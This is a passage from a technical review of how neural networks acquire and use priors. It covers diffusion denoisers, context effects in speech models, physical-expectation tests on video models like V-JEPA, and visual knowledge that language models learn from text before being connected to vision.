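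The most probable images showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable were full of fine texture. The ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities was about 10 to the power of 14,000. Textured photographs still occur because there are so many possible ones, even though each is extremely improbable. Probability in this sense therefore depends more on how much detail a picture contains than on how usual its subject is. A prior about the colour of strawberries would appear only as a difference in probability between two pictures that were identical except for that colour, and this analysis could not test for one because it used greyscale images.

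*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to noise that varies across an image or between coarse and fine detail. One network can then restore both blurred images and images with missing regions, since a missing region is equivalent to one with extremely strong noise. It can also use Bayes' rule to infer how an image was damaged.

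Both groups call a prior explicit if the network outputs a probability, so they call the prior in an ordinary diffusion model implicit and their own explicit. Shea draws the distinction differently. In Shea's terms, only the probability of the current image is explicit, and the general information about which images are likely is still implicit in the weights.

### Looking for the prior inside the network

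Denoisers clearly have priors that researchers can measure, but the measurements don't show which part of the network a prior comes from. In a UNet, the training loss depends only on the final output and doesn't assign separate roles to the blocks.

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, studied where a UNet trained on ImageNet removes noise. Older denoisers convert an image into a form where the picture occupies a few components and the noise is spread over all of them, then suppress the weak components. If a UNet works similarly, few channels should be active where it removes noise. Activity was spread over many channels in the encoder blocks but concentrated in a few channels in the middle and decoder blocks. The researchers infer that the encoder prepares the image, and that noise removal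 starts in the middle block and continues through the decoder. This is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with older denoisers rather than on interventions such as ablation.

They also averaged each of the middle block's 512 channels over all image positions. More noise in the image made these averages larger but barely changed their proportions, which suggests that the middle block mostly represents the clean image behind the noise. Some channels responded only to particular content, such as dog faces. When the researchers grouped images by their channel averages, dogs clustered by pose rather than breed.

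A denoiser is designed to produce a content shift, such as an output of 1 for an input of 2. If noise removal starts in the UNet's middle block, the prior acts late relative to the encoder but early relative to the decoder. The original evidence also remains available, because direct connections carry the encoder's features to the decoder. In a diffusion model, representations also change between denoising steps, so searching by layer alone is incomplete. *SharedSAE* (2026) addresses this by describing activations from several blocks and steps with one common set of features.

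It is possible to build a denoiser whose prior does have its own place. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, designed a recurrent network that describes an image x by a list of feature activations z. It settles on the activations that minimise

‖x − Φz‖² / (2σ²) + γ × (sparsity penalty + ½ zᵀMz)

The matrix Φ turns the activations back into an image, so the first term measures how badly that image fits the input and corresponds to the likelihood. The second term is the prior, which favours few active features, and its matrix M records which pairs of features tend to occur together. The factor γ depends on the noise level, and the network learns how much weight to give the prior at each level, but in Pang and colleagues' feedback network the corresponding weights were fixed.

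After training on natural photographs, M linked edges that lie along a common line, and the network could restore long contours from very noisy images. Many of the network's units had lost their connection to the image and received input only from other units. Yun and colleagues also gave a standard diffusion model a picture of short, separate line segments and set its noise level as if the picture were noisy. The model filled in the missing edges, joining aligned segments into continuous contours. The similarity scores could not establish whether classifiers do this.

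Yun and colleagues' network denoises nearly as well as standard ones, so keeping the prior in a separate matrix, M, reduces performance only slightly. But the prior is in M because the researchers designed the network that way, and M still stores it implicitly, as a set of weights. A standard denoiser has no matrix reserved for the prior, and its weights may mix information about likely images with the computations that process the input.

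## Speech models: sounds that a language does not allow

A speech encoder offers a better test than a denoiser of whether an expectation can change what a network represents. A denoiser's task is to replace its input with something more likely, while a speech encoder only has to represent the sounds in a recording. Here the expectation comes from *phonotactics*, the restrictions that a language places on sequences of sounds. English words can begin with "tr" or "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". An English speaker therefore has reason to hear a sound halfway between "l" and "r" as an "r" after "t" and as an "l" after "s".

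Massaro and Cohen (1983), in *Phonological context in speech perception*, synthesised a range of sounds between "ree" and "lee" by varying the starting frequency of the third formant, one of the resonances that distinguish speech sounds. They placed each sound after "p", "t", "s" or "v" and asked people to identify it. The listeners leaned towards whichever consonant English permits in that position.

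### An ambiguous consonant in Wav2Vec2

In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) adapted this experiment for Wav2Vec2, a widely used speech network. Its convolutional layers compute a vector, called a frame, for every 20 milliseconds of sound. A transformer with 12 layers, or 24 in the large version, then lets each frame receive information from all earlier and later frames. In pretraining, the network learned to predict hidden stretches of sound from the rest, using 960 hours of English audiobooks without any text. Some copies then received further training, called *fine-tuning*, to transcribe speech into letters.

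The text-to-speech system would not pronounce "tlih" or "srih" as a syllable, so the researchers generated "lizz" and "rizz", cut off the final consonant, and joined the remaining syllables to a "t", "s" or "v" taken from other words. Software then morphed each "l" version into the matching "r" version in 11 steps, numbered 0 to 10. The researchers chose the vowel "ih" rather than "ee" because "tree" is a real word, and knowledge of words might have influenced the result.

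For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the frames of the ambiguous consonant, X. They compared this average with the activations for the clear "l" and the clear "r" at the ends of the continuum:

similarity to "r" = 1 − d(X, r) / (d(X, r) + d(X, l))

Here d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). If X is 0.2 from "r" and 0.3 from "l", its similarity to "r" is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A value above 0.5 counts as a preference for "r".

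In the last layer of the fine-tuned network, the preference switched from "l" to "r" at step 4 after "t" and at step 6 after "s". A prior would have this effect. Suppose that the sound at step 5 fits "l" and "r" equally well, and that each step toward "r" triples the odds of "r". If "t" makes "r" three times as likely as "l" before the sound is heard, and "s" does the reverse, then the two become equally likely at step 4 after "t" and at step 6 after "s". At step 5, the probability of "r" is 75% after "t" and 25% after "s", while at step 0 the two probabilities differ by only about 1 percentage point.

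The measured difference was also largest for the most ambiguous sounds, but this only weakly supports the Bayesian account. Similarity is measured against the two ends of the continuum, so it is always 0 or 1 there, and any effect of context has to peak somewhere in between.

The shift was absent in the first transformer layer, emerged at around layer 4 and persisted to the output. In the network trained only on audio, the shift emerged at layer 4 or 5 and was weaker. An untrained network showed no clear shift, and neither did one pretrained on 600 hours of non-speech recordings. Learning to transcribe therefore strengthens the effect but doesn't seem necessary for it. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema call their experiments exploratory, and the evidence comes from two synthetic voices and a single pair of consonants.

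### Encoded context or a moved category?

The activations for the ambiguous consonant might differ after "t" and "s" because they also record which consonant came before. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that single frames carry such information. For example, they subtracted the average activation after voiceless sounds from the average after voiced ones to find the direction that encodes whether the previous sound was voiced. They did the same for the current and next sounds. The directions for the three positions were nearly at right angles to one another, so a network can record a sound's neighbours separately from the sound itself.

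De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also trained linear probes to distinguish "l" from "r" in recordings of English words, and these probes showed the shift too. But the recordings follow English phonotactics, so the expectation could come from the probes rather than the speech model, as with the blurred dot. The probes could have learned to treat the trace of a preceding "t" as evidence for "r".

The similarity measure avoids this because it involves no training. It also compares the ambiguous sound with clear sounds in the same context. If "t" only added a trace of itself to every activation, the ambiguous sound and both clear sounds would move together, and their relative distances would hardly change. The measured shift therefore suggests that the context moved the ambiguous sound relative to the clear ones, as a content shift requires.

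The shift does not necessarily destroy information about the sound's original step on the continuum. If later layers still encode which consonant came before, they could in principle correct for its effect. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema did not test whether the original step can still be recovered.

### A learned rule or acoustic context?

Context can affect how people hear a sound even when no sequence is forbidden. Fowler, Best and McRoberts describe how adults judge sounds between "da" and "ga" differently after "al" than after "ar", although English allows all four combinations. The tongue position for one consonant carries over into the next, a process called *coarticulation*, and listeners seem to allow for it. Similar effects occur in infants and some animals, so knowledge of which sequences a language allows can't be the only cause.

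The design of the Wav2Vec2 experiment rules out some acoustic explanations. The researchers attached the "t" and the "s" to the same recorded syllables, so coarticulation could not have left clues in the "l" or "r". They morphed each continuum separately, with some manual alignment, so a given step may sound slightly different after "t" than after "s". But the untrained network and the one trained on non-speech sounds received the same files and showed no clear shift. A difficulty remains because training on speech teaches a network about coarticulation as well as phonotactics.

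Two further controls could separate these explanations:

- **Non-speech context.** Researchers could replace the "t" and "s" with noises that have similar frequencies but do not sound like speech. If the shift remained, acoustic context would be enough to explain it.
- **Another language.** They could train the same architecture on a language that permits "tl" or "sr". If the shift then disappeared for the same recordings, it would have to depend on the sequences in the training data.

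Even a shift that passed both tests might reflect how often each sequence occurs rather than a general rule. Moreton's *Structural constraints in the perception of English stop-sonorant clusters* compares these two explanations of the human bias. In related experiments, Moreton found that the relative frequency of the alternatives did not influence the effect, which supports the rule explanation for people. Testing Wav2Vec2 on one pair of consonants cannot show which explanation applies to the model.

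Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, came closer to isolating a rule. English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan", because the "n" takes on the lip position of the following "p". They have no such reason to say "cleam spoon". The researchers played recordings of both pronunciations to a fine-tuned Wav2Vec2 and checked whether it still transcribed "clean".

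The network restored the intended consonant more often where the change was natural, but also did so in 40% of the unnatural cases. Since "cleam" is not a word, vocabulary could explain some of these corrections. In a second experiment, the altered form was also a word, as when "a quick run picks you up" becomes "a quick rum picks you up". The network made far fewer corrections there, but still corrected natural changes more often than unnatural ones. Memorised word pairs cannot explain all the corrections either, because the network corrected "mab brother" to "mad brother" although this pair never occurred in its transcription training.

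Pouw and colleagues also looked for the correction inside the network. When the network transcribed "clean", probes identified the consonant as "m" in the early and middle layers and as "n" in the last ones. When it transcribed "cleam", they identified "m" throughout. To find the cause, the researchers patched activations from "thim packet", which the network had transcribed as "thin packet", into a run on "thim leaflet". The transcription changed from "thim" to "thin" when they replaced the output of a single early MLP sublayer over the frames of the "l" with its output for the "p". Replacing it over the whole word had no greater effect.

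The neighbouring sound therefore causes the correction. This could happen through a learned rule about "n" before "p", or through acoustic contrast, if the "p" makes the sound before it seem less like a lip consonant. Testing with a non-speech context would help distinguish these explanations here as well.

### Mandarin tones

A more recent experiment challenges the idea that training on audio alone is enough. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) applied the same similarity measure to Mandarin, in which a syllable's pitch distinguishes words. Tone 4 falls from a high pitch and tone 3 starts low, but after a syllable that ends high, tone 3 starts higher and resembles tone 4. Listeners compensate by identifying an ambiguous syllable as tone 3 more often in this position.

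Kirby and colleagues used recordings of 40 speakers to create about 13,700 continua between the two tones, each with 14 steps. The test syllable came alone or after one of three other tones. In a Wav2Vec2 trained only on Mandarin audio, the similarities showed no compensation at any layer. A version fine-tuned for transcription showed small shifts in later layers, but their pattern across contexts differed from that of human listeners.

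The Mandarin experiment tests compensation for coarticulation rather than phonotactics, because Mandarin allows both test tones after all three context tones. Its result is therefore not a failed replication. If audio-only training had taught Wav2Vec2 to adjust every sound to its acoustic surroundings, the tones should have shifted too. They did not, which makes a purely acoustic explanation of the "l" and "r" result somewhat less likely. The comparison is loose, however, because pitch also varies with the speaker, the intonation and the neighbouring consonants, which may make the effect of the previous tone harder to learn.

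The measure would also have missed any effect of a high preceding tone that moved the whole continuum, including its ends, by the same amount, because the relative distances would have stayed the same. Kirby and colleagues did find some compensation using probes on both versions of the network, but they had trained the probes on syllables from natural sentences, so the probes could have learned the effects of context themselves. For isolated syllables, the probes on the fine-tuned network were strongly biased towards tone 4 whatever the pitch. The researchers speculate that this reflects how common tone 4 is in Mandarin speech, though they had balanced the two tones in the probes' training data.

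### Unused acoustic information in audio language models

An audio language model answers questions about recordings, so its language model has to use what the earlier stages pass on. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested 19 open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks. They measured what the models gained from the sound itself by comparing accuracy on the original recordings with accuracy on synthetic voices reading the same words. For questions about patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, the original sound added 3.1 points for the average open model and 26.4 points for Gemini.

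The researchers then probed two of the open models layer by layer to see whether they had encoded the missing information. In judging which of two segments had the higher pitch, a probe on layer 4 of Gemma-4 12B was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the model's own answers (chance is 50%). For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe was right 88.0% of the time and the model's answers 54.3%.

These gaps overstate how much encoded information the models fail to use, because the probes learned from labelled examples and, for pitch, also received the segment boundaries, which the models had to find themselves. Training small sets of additional weights in selected layers improved the models' answers by about 27 points on average across 11 probed tasks, but raised the accuracy of last-layer probes by only 6.7 points in Gemma and 11.0 in Qwen. This suggests that much of the improvement came from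 better use of information that the models already encoded.

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) intervened on such information directly. They tested four models on recordings with matched wording, where only intonation or tone of voice distinguished a question from a statement or one emotion from another. In 7 of 11 model-task combinations, the correct category could be read from late layers but had too little effect on the answer. DeSTA2.5-Audio labeled every recording a statement unless the text indicated otherwise, even though a linear probe could perfectly separate its activations for questions and statements.

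Adding the average difference between two categories to a late activation moved the answers in the expected direction in all 18 cases tested. In one case, Qwen's detection rate for angry speech rose from 37% to 100%. Adding a large enough difference also made the model label some neutral recordings as angry, so the intervention biased the answer rather than restoring the model's ability to distinguish angry speech from neutral speech.

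A model can fail to use evidence for reasons other than a prior. Gemma's answers about pitch were close to guessing, which suggests no particular expectation. DeSTA always answered "statement", which looks more like late addition, with a default answer outweighing the encoded intonation, but it could also be a simple preference for that word. A later section examines a similar gap between what vision-language models encode and what they answer.

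The phonotactic shift and the unused acoustic information can both be real because they arise at different stages and concern different properties of speech. The shift occurs while the speech encoder is identifying a consonant, and it mainly affects ambiguous sounds. The unused information has already reached the language model. The same system could therefore encode an unclear "l" after "t" as closer to "r", preserve the rising pitch of a speaker's question, and still fail to recognise the question.

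## Video models: surprise at impossible events

Researchers can detect a speech model's expectation about a consonant only when the sound is unclear. With video, they can separate the expectation from the evidence by stopping a clip, letting a model predict what comes next, and comparing the prediction with the frames that follow.

### The violation-of-expectation test

Developmental psychologists use the *violation-of-expectation* test to study what infants expect, since infants cannot tell them. They show infants a possible and an impossible version of the same event and measure how long the infants look at each. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and either come out on the other side or never reappear. If infants look longer when the ball never reappears, psychologists infer that they expected it to go on existing.

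Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA, a video network developed at Meta. Its *encoder* is a transformer that cuts a 16-frame clip into small blocks, each two frames long, and computes a vector for each. Its *predictor* is a smaller transformer that takes the vectors of the visible blocks and outputs vectors for the hidden ones. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted vectors and the correct ones, which a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the complete clip.

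V-JEPA predicts in representation space, not in pixels. Its encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, whereas a pixel predictor has to predict them too.

To run the test, Garrido and colleagues gave the model the first few frames of a short window and let it predict the rest:

surprise = distance between the predicted and the encoded representation of the later frames

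"Surprise" here just means prediction error. The researchers moved the window along the video two frames at a time and averaged the errors. In each pair, they counted the video with the higher average as the one the model classified as impossible.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each video has four windows. The possible video has errors of 0.55, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.56, which average 0.56. The impossible video has the same errors except in the third window, where the ball fails to appear and the error is 0.60. Its average is higher, at 0.57, so the model gets this pair right. In a second pair, set in a busier scene, the possible video averages 0.59 and the impossible one 0.60. The model gets this pair right too, but the possible video in the busier scene has a higher average error than the impossible one in the first scene.

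For object permanence, the average gap in error between the videos in a pair was about 0.008, while the errors of the possible videos had a standard deviation of about 0.016. Pairing removes most of this variation. When videos were compared without pairing, average surprise was higher for a possible video than for an impossible one 38% of the time. Using each video's maximum surprise instead reduced this to 19%, compared with 24% for people.

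### What V-JEPA learned from ordinary video

Garrido and colleagues used three sets of paired videos. IntPhys contains simulated scenes in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. GRASP is also simulated and adds properties such as gravity and collisions. InfLevel-lab contains filmed scenes. V-JEPA's accuracy was 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50% on each set.

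As a baseline, the researchers tested 20 untrained copies of the network, which scored between 51% and 52% on each IntPhys property. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better, as did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to identify which of two videos was impossible. The language models' low scores are harder to interpret, because a model can encode a violation and still answer wrongly, as the audio language models did with pitch. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

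Accuracy depended heavily on the training videos. A model trained only on short clips of hand-object actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance, while one trained on tutorial videos did well. A model trained repeatedly on the same 128 hours of tutorials scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. Even a model with only 115 million parameters exceeded 85%. Since the architecture was the same across the training sets, the expectations must come largely from the data. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects.

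That conclusion does not apply to every kind of physics. Training a smaller V-JEPA produced no significant gain on GRASP's tests of colour constancy, solidity or collisions. The researchers also chose the number of visible frames separately for each property to maximise accuracy, so the headline figures are the best the model could achieve. They report that fixing this number had only a minor effect on V-JEPA.

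### Harder tests and newer models

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on both tests, using each model's best run.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 |
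| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| People | not tested here | 96.4 |

V-JEPA 2, a later version trained on more video, did slightly better than V-JEPA on the new test but worse on the old one. Bordes and colleagues suspect that the longer gaps require more memory than the models have. The models also scored near chance when the camera was fixed, so camera movement is not the main problem.

Cosmos does well on IntPhys (85.4%) without learning its own abstract targets, which complicates the case for predicting in representation space. Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor because it predicts a compressed code designed for regenerating the picture.

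Newer work has not closed the gap. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on video generators and encoders to recognise impossible videos, but their accuracy on IntPhys 2 was only about 55% to 68%. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds physical measurements over time to the training data, reached 57.8% on GRASP, 2.2 points above a matched control.

*The Flip Test* (2026) gave 11 video generators pairs of nearly identical starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. In simulated scenes, no generator got both outcomes right in more than 5.3% of pairs, although random guessing would achieve 25%. A generator that produces the same outcome for both frames gets every pair wrong, so a strong prior and little sensitivity to the detail that determines the outcome would explain these low scores.

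### Could low-level differences explain the scores?

A model might have a higher error on the impossible video for a reason unrelated to physics, such as more movement. To control for this, IntPhys and IntPhys 2 use sets of four videos. In one set, a ball rolls along a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or changes direction. The two possible videos are those where the ball continues along the clear path or changes direction on the blocked one. A model whose error is always higher when the ball changes direction would be right about the clear path and wrong about the blocked one, scoring 50%. Higher error for one kind of motion therefore cannot explain V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys.

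The other two benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel-lab, have weaker controls. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could score well on some GRASP videos by using irrelevant features. When they relabelled InfLevel-lab so that the models no longer needed to remember an earlier scene, scores rose for both trained and untrained networks.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that V-JEPA 2 has the kind of bias that sets of four are meant to expose. In their simulation, a falling ball reaches either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops or keeps falling. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, in both cases, even though a ball should stop on a platform. A single error threshold for "impossible" wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the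 ball stopped on a platform. In a separate test on other videos, freezing a clip on a single frame raised the error on average, and changing its colours throughout lowered it.

Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) raise a different objection in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*. Matched pairs do not separate violations of physics from violations of the ordinary statistics of visual motion, and an object that jumps across the screen violates both. They therefore tested whole videos that were flipped left to right, which leaves the physics intact, or turned upside down or played backwards, which can violate gravity or momentum. On GRASP, V-JEPA's prediction error rose only for the physically implausible changes. On IntPhys, it rose for the left-right flips instead. The result comes from a conference abstract without effect sizes, and IntPhys does not specifically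 test gravity, but a rise in error for mirrored videos is hard to explain if the model's expectations are purely physical.

The IntPhys videos with screens count against the simplest version of this objection. When the violation happened out of sight, no frame showed a jump, yet the largest V-JEPA still chose the wrong video in fewer than 1% of pairs. It must have used some relation between what went behind the screen and what came out.

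Another check is whether the extra error occurs where the violation does. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the region and time of each violation and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. For one small V-JEPA trained on recordings from children's head-mounted cameras, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs. This is partly because the model was weak, with an accuracy of 44% by the global measure and 47% by the local one. A model trained on similar recordings provides clearer evidence. Its accuracy on continuous motion fell from about 80% to 54% when only the marked regions counted, so much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. But for a larger V-JEPA, accuracy on the same property rose from 68% to 73%.

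### Is the expectation in the encoder or the predictor?

Surprise is the difference between the predictor's expectation and the encoder's representation of what happened. If the encoder represented the expected event instead of the impossible one, the two would match and there would be no surprise. V-JEPA's success on IntPhys is therefore evidence against a complete content shift in the encoder, but a partial shift is still possible.

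The predictor also sends nothing back to the encoder, so a prediction can be wrong without altering the encoding of later frames. In Pang and colleagues' network, by contrast, feedback connections produced an illusory square. The expectation also does not have to be present in the encoding of any single frame. A picture of a screen looks the same whether or not there is a ball behind it, so any expectation about the ball depends on earlier frames.

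The encoder itself can combine information across frames. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on V-JEPA 2's encoder to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through, and declined towards the output. Suppressing short-range attention over time in the layers where the jump occurred lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 51.9%, but recognition of objects in still photographs fell by only 3.4 points. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports a much flatter pattern, with 69.8% accuracy in the first layer and a peak of 70.1%, so such probes may sometimes rely on low-level cues. These probes read the encoding of a clip that already contains the violation, so they can show that the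 encoder registers the violation but not that it expected anything else.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested the two components separately. They hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and checked whether the predictor's output for the hidden region was closer to the encoding of a scene with the ball or of one without it. Just after the ball disappeared, the output was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. About 0.3 seconds later, this had fallen to 0%, although a weak trace of the ball remained. The same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys.

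The encoder's vectors contained the missing information. When a box closed over the ball, a probe on the encoder's vectors for the box detected whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. But when the box opened after half a second, the encoder's probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed, so its result does not mean that it maintains a memory. The predictor's failure depends on the conditions. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the surroundings, as in the original training, one of three model sizes kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds.

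They then froze the encoder and trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps on simulated balls in boxes. Afterwards, the predictor predicted that the ball would be inside the box in every scene, and accuracy on IntPhys rose to 93.3%. The new expectation must be stored in the predictor's weights, since the encoder had not changed. This is late addition relative to the encoder. In Shea's terms, the general rule that a ball stays in its box is still implicit, but the prediction about a particular ball is explicit.

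The IntPhys score was a poor measure of whether the predictor had learned that a ball stays in a closed box. Training without the box examples raised accuracy just as much, to about 94%, but did not teach the predictor this. Even training on objects that appeared at a random position in every frame raised accuracy to 88.7%. Several kinds of learning can therefore raise the score, including some that have little to do with objects continuing to exist.

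The box training also made the prior too strong. In the test with the hidden moving ball, Xie and Alanwar let the predictor see the end of the clip, where the ball was gone. The predictor still favoured the ball's presence in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds after the ball disappeared. A predictor trained on natural video with different masks revised its prediction and favoured the ball's presence in only 5% of scenes after 0.8 seconds.

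## Language models: visual knowledge learned from text alone

V-JEPA learned its expectations from video. The language model in a VLM has usually learned only from text before its builders connect it to a vision encoder, so anything it knows about strawberries at that point comes from sentences about them.

### Asking a text-only model about appearances

The most direct way to test for a stored expectation is to ask for it without showing an image. *Memory colours* are the typical colours of familiar objects, and *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021) tests for them by asking a language model to fill in a missing colour in a sentence. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) describes a similar test of 14 text-only models. For objects that usually have a single colour, GPT-2's first choice was right only about 40% of the time, even with the sentence template that worked best for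 each object. One likely reason is *reporting bias*. Writers tend to leave out what readers take for granted, so they seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A prior learned from text therefore partly reflects how often people mention something rather than how often it occurs.

GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, but according to *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), later models trained on language alone still matched people poorly on the sensory and motor properties of words.

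Text-only models may store more about appearances than their first answer shows. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) had text-only Qwen3 models continue the captions of photographs, with or without an instruction to "see" the scene. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the continuation without the instruction discussed where the dish comes from, while the one with it described fried rice, an omelette and toppings. The researchers then compared the language model's activations with those of DINOv2, a vision encoder that had processed the photographs, by measuring the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common.

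The instruction to see increased this overlap, and removing sensory words from the continuations reduced it. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also reduced it, so the overlap depended on details that suited the scene. The instruction did not help when the model only read the caption. The knowledge was evidently in the weights, but it brought the activations closer to DINOv2's only as the model wrote it out, so in Shea's terms, writing made implicit information explicit.

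The similarity is coarse, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) found that a language model and DINOv2 shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 captioned images, but only 0.8% in one of 15 million. Both models place a rice dish near other food, but they overlap much less in which rice dishes they place closest together.

### Varying the text before attaching vision

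Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, investigated which kinds of text give a language model a head start with images. (This is not the group that studied shaded discs.) They ran more than 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 hours of processor time, so they could do what is usually too expensive with VLMs and retrain the model on different data. Each experiment had four steps:

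1. Train a language model from scratch on a chosen mixture of text. The standard model had 3 billion parameters and read 30 billion tokens, but the researchers also tried four other sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters.
2. Freeze the language model and a vision encoder, and train only the projection between them on 1 million captioned images.
3. Fine-tune the result on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which involve images.
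4. Test it on 16 sets of questions about images.

When the researchers varied the text, they kept the last three steps the same, including the order of the training images. A difference between two models' scores must therefore come from the text or from chance. Chance is a concern because every experiment used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between runs. The researchers also fixed the total amount of text, so adding one kind meant removing another.

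The test questions fall into four groups. General questions concern everyday scenes, and Knowledge questions require science or mathematics. OCR & Chart questions involve reading text and diagrams, and Vision-Centric questions include counting and judging depth.

Han and colleagues trained 16 models on one source each. The models that did best on Vision-Centric questions were trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about art or food. They then used another language model to label passages that involved reasoning (in code, mathematics or science) and passages that described visible things, and varied the share of each kind in the training text from 0% to 100%. Scores rose until reasoning made up 75% of the text. A little visual description mattered, but adding more soon made hardly any difference.

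A finer search tested 30 mixtures. The best, with 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, had an average score of 32.7%. The worst scored 30.7%, and one with 70% reasoning scored 32.6%, so a broad range of mixtures performs similarly and the exact optimum is uncertain.

The researchers also looked for a mixture that would not harm ordinary language skills. The best mixture for language drew 27.5% of its text from code, mathematics and academic sources. Raising this share to 50% increased visual accuracy from 32.4% to 33.3% and lowered language accuracy only from 53.0% to 52.7%. Raising it to 66.5% added just 0.1 points of visual accuracy and lowered language accuracy further.

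### A perception prior and a reasoning prior

Han and colleagues argue that a model gains both a *perception prior* and a *reasoning prior* from text. The first helps it recognise what is in an image, and the second helps it draw conclusions from what it recognises. Across 105 models, scores on General questions correlated with scores on OCR & Chart questions (rank correlation 0.37), and Knowledge scores correlated with Vision-Centric scores (0.33). Correlations between categories from different pairs were close to zero or slightly negative.

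The two parts also seem to come from different text. More reasoning text steadily improved scores on reasoning-heavy questions with each of three vision encoders. On perception-heavy questions, the trend depended on the encoder. Ordinary web pages were the best single source for these questions, and no narrower category of text consistently improved scores on them. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that the perception prior comes from the diversity of language.

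The evidence for a clean division is modest. A rank correlation of 0.37 means that one ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. The effects of scale do not consistently match the division either, since General and Knowledge scores belong to different parts but improved in much the same way with model size and amount of text. OCR & Chart scores, by contrast, depended more on model size than on the amount of text, and on Vision-Centric questions small models stopped improving early while the largest continued to improve.

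Han and colleagues also removed some of the image instructions used in fine-tuning. Removing perception instructions substantially reduced the perception-heavy scores, while removing reasoning instructions had only small or modest effects. They conclude that perception depends more on visual training, and reasoning more on text. However, their training data contained 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so removing the perception instructions also took away much more data.

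### The test at one trillion tokens

Han and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each to check whether the results hold at a larger scale. One used the mixture that was best for language, and the other used the balanced mixture with 50% code, mathematics and academic text. The table gives both models' scores after visual training.

| Questions | Best for language | Balanced | Gain |
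|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | 2.67 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | 0.67 |
| OCR & Chart | 21.49 | 23.63 | 2.14 |
| Vision-Centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | 0.28 |
| Average | 37.32 | 38.64 | 1.32 |

The balanced mixture was better in every group, which supports the practical recommendation. But the gains do not fit the explanation. If reasoning text mainly builds a reasoning prior, Knowledge and Vision-Centric scores should have gained the most, but they gained the least. At this scale, the balanced model was also better at predicting text, so it may have been a better language model overall. With one training run per mixture, a gain as small as 0.28 points could also be due to chance.

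### Expectation or ability?

Han and colleagues use "visual prior" for any implicit knowledge or capability acquired from text that helps with vision, and explicitly do not mean a Bayesian prior. Their term covers both expectations and abilities, which behave differently. An expectation favours a particular answer before the model receives the image, so "strawberries are red" helps when the strawberry is red and hurts when it is blue. An ability, such as counting or following a rule, should help in both cases.

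The reasoning prior is mostly an ability. Training on code improved visual reasoning, although the researchers classified only 3.7% of the code passages as describing anything visible. Code therefore probably didn't teach the models what to expect in a photograph. When the models had to explain their answers, raising the share of code reasoning from 0% to 100% increased the proportion of explanations that an AI judge rated sound from 4.5% to 9.5%. The explanations also became more than six times as long, so the models may have learned a style of explanation as well as how to reason better.

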